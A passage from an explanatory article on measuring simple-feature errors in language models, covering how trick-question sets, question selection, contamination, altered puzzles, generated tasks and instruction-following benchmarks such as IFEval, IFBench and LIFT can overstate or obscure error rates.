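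It also follows that a model's score in each category rests on only 15 responses, so a single response moves it by 6.7 percentage points. This matters for the paper's most interesting finding, which concerns reasoning mode. Overall, reasoning mode raised accuracy by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but the changes in individual categories were much larger and went both ways:

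| Category | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a request or sarcasm | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Answer already stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| Object that has to be present | +13.3 | −6.7 |
| Scope of a key word, such as "exactly" | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Folk physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

Tang calls this the "overthinking paradox" and suggests that a model sometimes starts with the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. That may well happen, but the biggest loss, 26.7 points, is a net change of four responses out of 15, and those 15 came from only five questions. On questions about the scope of key words, the two models moved in opposite directions, so extra reasoning does not consistently hurt there. The gains in the first two rows are more convincing because both models improved. On questions like the car wash one, in the third row, one model's result changed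 by two responses and the other's by one, which is almost no evidence either way.

Category averages can also hide large differences between models. On questions where an object has to be present, the eight models averaged 40%, tied for the lowest of any category. But GPT-4o and its smaller version both scored zero. Without these two older models, the average is about 53%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73% with reasoning mode off.

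Tang also translated all the questions into Chinese to check whether the errors came from the English wording. Average accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 64.0%, so the errors aren't specific to English. Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning mode improved from 77.3% to 83.3%.

Every model got the same three questions wrong in every run. Tang interprets these as blind spots that all the models share. The questions could also be ambiguous or their official answers wrong, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right without a human baseline. Testers should first recheck the questions that every model misses.

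### Choosing questions because models fail them

The students at EPFL chose questions that chatbots had failed. Kelly and colleagues filtered the questions for Humanity's First Exam in a similar way and are now collecting more. Google DeepMind launched the exam with a three-week public contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

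Keeping only the questions that a model misses is an efficient way to find errors, but it inflates the failure rate. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 easy questions. The model always gets 900 of them right and misses each of the other 100 half the time, so its true error rate on the 1,000 is 5%. The tester asks each question once and keeps those that the model misses. About 50 questions remain, all from the 100 that the model sometimes misses. If the tester then runs the model on those questions again, it will miss about 50% of them, ten times the true rate.

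More generally, let *q* be the chance that the model misses a given question in one run. A question survives the selection with probability *q*, so the expected error rate on the surviving set is

mean(*q*²) / mean(*q*) = mean(*q*) + variance(*q*) / mean(*q*).

The second term is the inflation. It is zero only if the model is equally likely to miss every question. It is large when a model is nearly perfect on most questions and unreliable on a few, which is roughly how the strongest current models behave.

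Kelly and colleagues used a milder filter. They ran each candidate question 20 times, four times on each of five models, and kept it if at least one run produced an error. If every model misses a question 3% of the time, independently in each run, the question has about a 46% chance of being kept. If every model misses it 0.1% of the time, the chance is about 2%. This filter therefore also gives the exam a much larger share of the more frequently missed questions than a random collection of easy questions would have.

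Choosing questions that certain models fail can also distort comparisons between models. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that the students mainly tried to defeat two leading models, so the questions may reflect those models' weaknesses. A newer model has an advantage on such a set even if it is no better overall, because the questions weren't chosen to make it fail. On the text-only questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, scored 60.4% and 70.6%. Their 2026 successors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored 83.3% and 84.0%. Much of that improvement is probably real, since newer models have improved on other tests too, but the choice of questions may have exaggerated it.

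A student needed only one bad answer from a model to submit a question, but the researchers ran each text question four times. A model that fails once will often succeed on the next attempt, which is why the 2025 models' scores might look surprisingly high for questions that had each produced a bad answer.

Defenders of these sets reasonably reply that a selected set still shows that a weakness exists. If a question is fair and a model repeatedly gets it wrong, the error is real however the question was chosen. For example, none of the models that Santelmo and colleagues tested scored above about 57% on the 21 questions that involve counting things in pictures. That is a concern for anyone who plans to have a model count stock from photographs.

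Santelmo and colleagues' second argument is that models that score well on a general index of ten established tests also tend to score well on the text-only questions in their set. They take this as evidence that the set measures general reasoning rather than unrelated tricks. This seems right, though the correlation doesn't show how often the errors happen in ordinary use. The set could rank models correctly and still give error rates ten times higher than those in ordinary use.

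To estimate an error rate, a tester has to choose questions without looking at any model's answers, and then keep all of them, including the ones that models get right. The best source is a random sample of real requests from the people who will use the model. If that isn't available, the tester can write questions on a list of topics fixed in advance, and report how many candidate questions there were and why they removed any. Tang's set is somewhat closer to this standard than the students' set. Tang chose the categories because models fail in them, but evidently didn't discard every easy question, since all eight models answered ten of the 100 correctly in every run.

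### When a question becomes famous

The second problem, *contamination*, has the opposite effect. Contamination is the presence of a test question or its answer in a model's training data. People post famous questions online with the correct answer and an explanation, and developers collect those pages along with other web text. A model trained on them can learn which answer follows the question. In Alvy's list, for instance, the correct answer appears directly under the question about 9.11 and 9.9.

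Developers can also fix a well-known failure on purpose. A 2024 article in the magazine Freethink noted that a quick round of extra training can remove an occasional embarrassing mistake. The model may then answer the well-known question correctly but still miss similar ones.

Tang suspects that something like this explains the high scores on exponential growth, since models have probably seen the lily-pad puzzle and similar ones many times. The scores alone can't confirm this, because a model that had learned the general principle would do just as well on the classic versions.

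The car wash question is now a poor test because any model trained on web text from after February 2026 has probably seen it, along with long discussions of the answer. A correct answer from such a model is weak evidence that it will notice other unstated conditions, but a wrong answer is still informative, arguably more so than before, because the model failed even though it had probably seen the answer.

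Test writers usually keep questions private to keep them out of models' training data. The SimpleBench team keeps most of its questions private. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for their exam and released only about 20% of the prompts. Santelmo and colleagues have published their whole set. This lets others check the questions and the official answers, but makes the set less useful for testing models trained after July 2026.

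Keeping test questions private does not stop a developer from training a model on similar ones. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, show only that models have become better at the kinds of questions it contains. This is a problem only if the improvement is narrow. Users need models to get better at noticing what a plan physically requires, but a model that has only learned that questions about whether to walk or drive are often tricks will still give bad advice about a boat or a broken phone.

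A private set also becomes less private each time a tester runs it on a model over the internet, because the company that operates the model receives the full text of every question. It is sensible to hold some questions back, record when each one was first sent to a provider, and replace old ones regularly. If a new model does much better on the old questions than on unused ones of similar difficulty, contamination is a likely explanation.

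## Altering known problems and generating new ones

A score on a fixed list of questions doesn't show whether a model would still be right with different numbers, or whether its wrong answers come from a similar question in its training data. A tester can learn more by changing a question in a controlled way and comparing the answers to both versions. Researchers have done this by varying the numbers or names in a template and editing famous puzzles until they are trivial. They have also written programs that generate new tasks of any length.

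### Changing the numbers in a template

The best-known template is the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, which asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1 because Alice is also his sister, and a model that answers M has failed to count her.

The problem has been public since May 2024. The journal version of the paper, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026 and reports results for dozens of models. It uses four variants of the problem with different values of N and M, none above 7, each run at least 30 times per model and prompt. The numbers don't affect how hard the question is, so a model that can solve it in general should score about the same on all four.

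Among the older models, GPT-4, released in 2023, was right almost every time on one variant and almost never on another, in 60 runs of each. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large, since the standard error for 60 runs is at most about 6.5 percentage points. GPT-4 averaged 48%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%, but these averages hide the problem because they make the question look moderately hard for the models. Most of the other models without a reasoning mode averaged below 40%. All of these models came out before 2025, so the results are historical.

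To test whether models failed because they couldn't handle family relations or simple sums, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the problem's first sentence and changed the question. In three controls, they asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are (M + 1). The last control is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original problem and also requires the model to count Alice. Models that scored near zero on the original did well on all three controls, and the swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The models could evidently do each part of the problem but failed to combine the parts when the question took the brother's point of view.

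Reasoning models did better, but many were still inconsistent. To reduce contamination, the team tested these models on newer versions of the problem, including one about male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, averaged 59% on the six variants of the friends problem, and its scores varied widely between them. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% over three such problems, and their scores varied only a little. (The paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong variation, but the paper's results don't support that.) One smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500, a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, but 0.3% on the friends problem.

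Changing only the numbers in a template doesn't protect it from contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released a month after the original problem was published and scored close to 100% on it. The model also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but did badly on a version with both Alice and Bob, which was unpublished when the model was released. Nezhurina and colleagues then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most variants, but it still did badly on the Alice-and-Bob version. A tester who suspects that a model was trained on a template therefore has to write a new template as well as new numbers.

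The Alice experiments use only a few closely related templates, a limitation the team acknowledges. The experiments show that a model can be inconsistent on an easy question, but not how often this happens on easy questions in general.

GSM-Symbolic applies the same idea to a wider range of problems. To build it, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, into templates, then changed the numbers and, in some versions, added irrelevant information. They reported that scores fell. Many people took this as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

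A reanalysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), finds much weaker support for that conclusion. It uses a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. The difference in performance between original and altered problems was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models tested. The altered problems also tended to have larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and this explained some or all of the drop for several models. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

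The reanalysis doesn't undermine the Alice results, because the numbers in those problems are all small and the swings in accuracy are very large. But it shows that a template test can easily go wrong. The variants have to be equally hard, and a drop of a few points needs a significance test that treats the problems, not just the runs, as a sample.

### Making a famous puzzle trivial

A model that solves a hard puzzle by remembering the published solution may give the same solution after a small edit has made the puzzle easy. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* with 97 well-known puzzles. They edited each one as little as possible to make the answer obvious, and called the edited puzzles "unpuzzles."

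One of the original problems has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can they all end up the same color?

Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colors and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For every chameleon to become maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both reach zero, which is possible only if their starting difference is a multiple of three. The same condition applies to the other two colors. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three, so the chameleons can never all become the same color.

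The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. The answer is yes, and finding it doesn't require remainders or a proof.

OpenAI's o1 answered "yes" to the trivial version but used the method of the original proof. It found a quantity that meetings never change, showed that only an all-maroon island was consistent with it, and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. This argument rules out all purple and all yellow, but it doesn't show that all maroon can be reached. A simple pairing of chameleons shows that, but the model never gave one. Malek and colleagues scored final answers separately from the reasoning, so they counted this answer as correct.

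The table gives results for six of the models they tested. The first two score columns cover all 97 pairs, and the last two cover a follow-up test on 64 of the trivial versions.

| Model | Original, 97 | Trivial, 97 | Trivial, 64 | Trivial and reworded, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024, history) | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 (2024, history) | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
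| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 (2025) | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 30.9 percentage points and o3 lost 13.4. (The paper's text gives 9.1 points for o3, which doesn't match its table.) For o3 the difference is 13 questions out of 97, which is probably too many to be chance, but the true gap could easily be half or nearly twice as large.

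The wrong answers suggest that remembering the original puzzles caused the errors. Four annotators looked for material from the original puzzle or its solution that didn't belong in the answer to the trivial one. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 of the trivial versions wrong, and 30 of those answers contained such material. In 20 of them, the model gave nearly the whole solution to the original puzzle. Malek and colleagues call this "reasoning delirium."

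Another possible explanation is that the models couldn't solve the trivial problems. The follow-up test checks for this by keeping the logic of each trivial version but changing its setting. For example, the chameleons become 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The two groups of 31 can pair off as the chameleons did, but the text no longer resembles the famous puzzle.

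All nine models in the follow-up test scored higher on the reworded versions. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and o3's from 75% to 80%. The most likely explanation is that the familiar wording had been prompting the models to give the memorized solution, since a change of setting shouldn't have helped if they had been unable to do the reasoning.

The control is imperfect because o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new versions, and although the researchers checked and edited them, some may be clearer than the versions they replaced. The gain for o3 is also only about three questions. Memory also can't explain all the errors, since GPT-4o still missed nearly half of the reworded questions. Some of those questions may not have been as obvious as intended. Malek and colleagues' main results have no human baseline, and an ordinary reader might well need a minute to see how the chameleons pair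 off.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) starts with 25 classic riddles and logic problems and alters them so that the remembered answer is wrong. As a control, 43 of the more open-ended variants have a second version that restricts the possible answers, for example to three plausible options. A model that fails the open question but passes the restricted one can do the reasoning when the wording steers it away from the familiar answer.

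### Trivial riddles on 2026 models

Newer models have superseded all those in the table. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on newer models in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so nothing needs explaining.

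Nine models answered each item ten times, averaging 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred people at Princeton University did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%). About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

Results varied widely among leading models, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% on the real riddles to 34.6% on the altered ones, and GPT-5.4 from 86.0% to 43.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%, above the human average for the altered riddles.

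Fascendini and colleagues also measured memorization directly, by giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. This is good evidence that memorization contributes to the errors. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, and one did far better than the other on the altered versions. Evidently, a model that has memorized a riddle can still answer the altered version correctly.

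These results probably overstate how often current models make this mistake in ordinary use. Fascendini and colleagues ran no model in reasoning mode and asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. In Malek and colleagues' tests, the reasoning models generally did better on the trivial versions.

Some of the altered items are also odd questions. One describes a boat full of people, adds that more than one person is on it, and asks how this can be. The wording suggests a catch. The researchers consider the objection that it is sensible for a model to expect a trick in something written like a riddle. They reply that the model still failed to check whether there was one. Their reply seems right for the cowboy item, where the dates are plain, but less clearly so for the boat.

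The human baseline makes this test more useful than most, although it averages fewer than ten usable answers per riddle. People answered the altered riddles incorrectly about one time in five, so a tester who wants to measure errors on simple features should probably keep only the items that nearly everyone gets right.

### Generating tasks by program

A program can generate unlimited new questions and calculate the right answers. It can also make a task longer without changing the kind of reasoning required. Malek and colleagues did this for several tasks, including word counting, logic, and word problems with irrelevant sentences. All the models they tested were from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the design is still useful.

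In the word-counting task, the model gets a paragraph and a list of words and counts how often each word occurs. With one word and a paragraph of at least 50 words, GPT-4o scored 100% and DeepSeek-R1 95%. With six words and a paragraph of at least 150 words, GPT-4o scored 30% and DeepSeek-R1 35%. OpenAI's o1 still scored 95% on the six-word task, but fell below 40% when counting three or more words in texts of at least 2,000 words.

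These figures are *pass@5* scores, which count a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds, so a user who asks once would have seen far more errors than they suggest. If every attempt has probability *a* of success, pass@5 is 1 − (1 − *a*)⁵. A pass@5 of 35% then corresponds to about 8% on a single attempt, assuming that all the tasks are equally hard for the model. Each score is also based on only 20 tasks, so one task changes it by five percentage points.

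Most models were much worse at counting a single letter than at counting words, at least partly because models process text as tokens instead of letters. On the shorter paragraphs, o1 scored 100%, and the other six models scored 30% or less.

One of the logic tasks uses formulas that join simple statements with "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives. The model sees four ways of assigning true or false to the statements and has to pick the one that makes the formula true. The program controls how deeply the formula is nested. With eight different statements, o1's accuracy fell from 98% at depth 4 to 80% at depth 8 and 43% at depth 12. R1's fell from 98% to 78% and then 38%. Guessing would give 25%, so neither model was far above chance at the greatest depth. Malek and colleagues saw models looking for quick ways to eliminate options instead of working through the formula, which works only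 when the formula is small.

A companion task asks for the negation of a formula, again from four options, and R1's scores on it look wrong. When the statements were single letters, R1 scored 15% at depth 4 but 82% at depth 12. A model that can negate the deep formulas should be able to negate the shallow ones, and 15% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The cause was probably something other than reasoning, such as the answer format or the marking. Reading a sample of the answers behind any surprising score can help catch such problems.

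The tests with irrelevant sentences use arithmetic stories about people who own, give away and eat apples. The program adds people who don't matter to the question and up to 60 sentences about them, such as how generous they are. With one extra person, adding 60 sentences lowered R1's pass@5 from 75% to 50%. With four extra people, it fell from 65% to 25%. o1's score dropped by only 5 and 15 points, or one and three tasks out of 20, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved by 10 points with one extra person. The irrelevant text clearly hurt R1, but there is only weak evidence that it hurt o1.

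This test is closer to ordinary use than the logic task, because people often give a chatbot more background than it needs. But the 60 extra sentences also make the text much longer, so the test doesn't measure only how well a model ignores distractions. A better comparison would add the same amount of text in both conditions and vary only whether it mentions the people and apples in the story.

### Are long tasks trivial or just tedious?

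Malek and colleagues describe their generated tasks as easy but "tedious" for people, and say that raising the settings makes them more tedious without making them harder. This fairly describes the individual steps but not the whole task. Most people asked to count how often six words appear in a 2,000-word text would make mistakes too, and nobody could tell at a glance that a count of 17 should have been 18. Such an error doesn't meet the third condition for a simple-feature error, that a competent person would see the feature at once.

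Small error rates also build up over many steps, just as they do over the many requirements of a long report. If a model got each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete a 31-step task correctly 97% of the time and a 1,023-step task only 36% of the time. We should therefore expect the success rate to fall as tasks get longer, even for a model that understands the task and makes only occasional errors.

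*LEAD* (2026), a paper on long puzzles, likewise reports that accuracy falls quickly with length even when every step is simple. It cites recent work that attributes failures more often to errors in carrying out a plan than to an inability to make one. Letting the model write and run a program removes much of the problem. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two leading models got about 1% of long circuit problems right without tools and 44 of 50 with code execution. Many users' chatbots can now run code, so a published failure on a long task may not apply to them.

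Length still matters for work such as the supplier report, which has many easy requirements, but the reader can check each of those separately. To measure simple-feature errors with generated tasks, a tester should keep each task short enough that people answer it correctly in a few seconds, and use the program to vary the content. A tester who also wants long tasks can use the short ones to check whether the model does a single step reliably.

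### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute about long tasks began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They reported that reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek "collapse" on puzzles beyond a certain size. They used four puzzles with adjustable difficulty, two of which became the focus of the dispute.

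In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

In every puzzle, accuracy fell to near zero at some size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalize.

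Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The strongest objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs can't all get across in a boat that holds three, so the experiment wrongly marked models as failing these puzzles. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops those cases, though it describes this as a change in "puzzle dynamics" and doesn't say that they were impossible. It adds that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and that three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

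Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. A full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi is very long, and models sometimes stop early and write that they are leaving out the rest. Marking such an answer as a failure doesn't show whether the model was unable to solve the puzzle or only cut the list short. But by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues also found that with ten disks the first illegal move usually came within about the first 100 of 1,023. An answer cut short would be correct up to where it stopped, so the length limit can't explain an early wrong move.

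Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle, so errors accumulating at a constant rate don't fully explain the results either. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40. A model that made errors that often at every size would fail roughly half of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them.

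Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though with too few trials for firm statistics. The models could produce the right method, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the program is a standard textbook example that they had almost certainly seen. Shojaee and colleagues give much the same reason for not allowing tools.

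A replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro partly supports both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the model didn't need to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, it handled 100 pairs with a boat that held four, but struggled with four or five pairs when the boat held three.

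Solving the 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, repeating the same two trips. With three seats there is no such routine, and the model has to search for a safe order. For this model, at least, the number of moves did not predict difficulty well.

Researchers have since run the puzzles on somewhat newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine puzzles to six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable at levels where the others often failed. The best models could therefore handle harder puzzles, but they still had limits. The study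 can't settle the argument about length, because it counts any answer that is incomplete or that the checking program can't read as a "collapse". Newer models have also replaced those it tested.

Neither side's results are strong evidence about simple-feature errors, since few people could write out 255 correct moves without a slip. A single illegal move, however, counts as such an error, because anyone looking at the pegs would notice a large disk on top of a small one. Testers using these puzzles should therefore record where the first illegal move occurs and count unfinished answers separately.

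## Checking simple requirements inside longer tasks

Trick questions and altered puzzles are each built around one easy feature. A long request in ordinary work contains many, and a model may get all but one right. For example, an otherwise good answer may run over a word limit or misstate a price that the user supplied. To catch such errors, a tester has to split the request into separate requirements and check each one.

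### Turning a request into a checklist

Take the report on heat-pump suppliers again. Suppose the user attaches three suppliers' brochures and asks for a comparison of at most 800 words. It has to cover all three suppliers, put their prices in a table, give each warranty period and recommend one supplier for a small house. The tester can turn this into a list of yes-or-no checks:

| Requirement | How to check it |
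|---|---|
| At most 800 words | A program counts the words |
| All three suppliers appear | A program searches for the names |
| The prices are in a table | A program finds the table, and a person or model judge confirms that it holds prices |
| Each supplier has a warranty period | A person or model judge reads the report |
| Prices and warranty periods match the brochures | A program or person compares them with a list of correct figures |
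| The recommendation suits a small house | A person or model judge decides |

A program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, so it should do every check it can do reliably. The fifth row is harder to check this way. Once the tester has written down the three correct warranty periods, a program can search the report for them, but a crude search would also pass a report that matched the right periods to the wrong suppliers. The last row needs judgment, and a model judge is cheaper than a person for this, but it also makes mistakes.

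A tester listing a task's requirements can easily miss one. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark of everyday search tasks, sorts requirements into content, scope, completeness, quantity, format and setting, and a tester can use these categories as a reminder. Scope is probably the easiest to forget, since a limit on dates or permitted sources often appears in a subordinate clause. The tester should also list conditions that the user left unstated because they are obvious, such as giving all the prices in the same currency.

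### Benchmarks that a program can mark

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, the best-known test of stated requirements. IFEval needs no judge because it uses only instructions that a short program can check, such as writing without commas or ending with an exact phrase. It has 541 prompts, each with at least one instruction from 25 types.

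Even these checks can give the wrong result. If a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a simple program can record a miss because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks versions of the answer with the formatting marks, first line or last line removed, and passes the answer if any version meets the instruction. This allows for an opening like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that meets its word limit only after a line is removed.

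The 2023 results are dated, but they show that a score depends on whether we count instructions or whole prompts. On the strict score, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%.

IFEval no longer separates good models. The top open model on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, had reached 95.0% by June 2026. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that such scores partly reflect training on IFEval's 25 types of instruction. They wrote 58 new types and added them to real users' chatbot requests to make IFBench, a set of 300 prompts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025, scored below 50% on it.

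Many of the new instructions are also harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove the point about training. Pyatkin and colleagues' training experiments provide better evidence. Adding more of IFEval's instruction types to a model's training raised its IFEval score but had less effect on its IFBench score.

IFBench scores have since risen a lot. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing firm, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the research institute that developed IFBench, listed 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and between 54.3% and 58.6% for three Claude models. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, scored nearly 20 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at following precise instructions, even though the two had the same score on Artificial Analysis' index of general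 ability.

Many IFBench failures, however, aren't simple-feature errors, because a reader would have to count or check word by word to notice them. For example, one instruction requires two statements for every question in the text, and another forbids consecutive words that start with the same letter. IFEval's instructions are easier to check at a glance, but models now follow nearly all of them in short answers. A tester who cares about reports and emails would learn more from a checklist made from real requests than from either score.

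### Requirements met and answers that meet them all

Suppose a model meets each requirement with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then meets all *n* requirements with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per requirement,

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A model that meets 95% of requirements would get a ten-part request fully right only about 60% of the time. To get 95% of such requests fully right, it would have to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time.

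The figure that matters depends on how the answer will be used. An editor who will check every line mainly needs to know how many corrections to expect, while someone who will forward the answer unread needs to know the share of answers with no misses.

The share of fully correct answers can depend heavily on whether misses fall in the same answers. If a model meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time, that share can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the misses always occur together, and 50% if no answer has more than one miss, because the ten 5% failure rates then add up.

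Misses may cluster because the model sometimes loses track of the whole request. Suppose this happens in 10% of answers, where the model meets each requirement half the time, and the other 90% contain no mistakes. The model still meets 95% of requirements overall, but about 90% of its answers are fully correct, compared with 60% if misses were independent. Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. For example, a report that stays under 800 words is more likely to omit a warranty period. This kind of dependence pushes the share of fully correct answers below 60%.

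Adding requirements can also make each one harder to meet. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) distinguishes two ways of multiplying success rates to predict how often a model will meet every requirement. The first uses the rate for each instruction given alone, and the second uses the rates when all the instructions appear together. If a model meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time when it is given alone, but 90% of the time when all ten are given together, the first method predicts 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the second predicts 0.90¹⁰, or about 35%. Running the full request many times and counting the complete answers is safer than relying on either prediction.

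### Requirements in a long document

IFEval and IFBench apply every instruction to the whole answer, and neither has more than three instructions per prompt. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that is closer to drafting a report. Most of its requests give a topic and an outline, with requirements for particular sections. Some have no outline, so each requirement applies to the whole document. A program checks some requirements, and a model judge checks others, including whether a section covers its required content.

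| Model | Score with outline | Score without outline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

These scores are weighted shares of requirements met, so 0.96 doesn't mean that 96% of the documents were flawless. A request can have as many as 80 requirements, so even a high score can include several misses. The model judge agreed only moderately with people (F1 score of 0.73), so some of the recorded misses are probably marking errors, and the judge may also have passed some sections that it should have failed.

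Most models did worse on requests without an outline, even though those requests had far fewer requirements. One plausible reason is that a model can break a rule for the whole document at any point in it. GPT-5 nano, a small model, did better without an outline, perhaps because the number of requirements affects it more. When Goldstein and colleagues added requirements to other parts of a document, GPT-5 nano's score on a given section fell by about 5.5% per step, compared with 1.5% or less for four stronger models.

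A program generated these requests, and some of the combinations are odd. In a sample request about the Ice Hockey World Championships, one section has to be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. The German word is *Turnier*, so a model that writes natural German will fall short of the count unless it inserts the English word. The request is a fair test of whether a model follows instructions, though few users would ask for this combination.

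### Summaries of a supplied text

Every sentence in a summary must be supported by the source text. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, measures how often models break this rule. In the version of its test introduced in late 2025, it gave each model more than 7,700 articles to summarize. Its detector scored each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counted any summary that scored below 0.5 as a hallucination.

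Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. So stronger models don't always summarize more faithfully. Rates were higher for long and technical articles. Newer models have replaced most of those on the list, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

Vectara's prompt also requires that the summary not exceed 20% of the original's length and that it have no introductory remarks. The hallucination rate doesn't measure whether a summary meets either requirement. A summary half as long as the article would pass if the article supported every sentence, so a tester who needs short summaries has to check the length separately.

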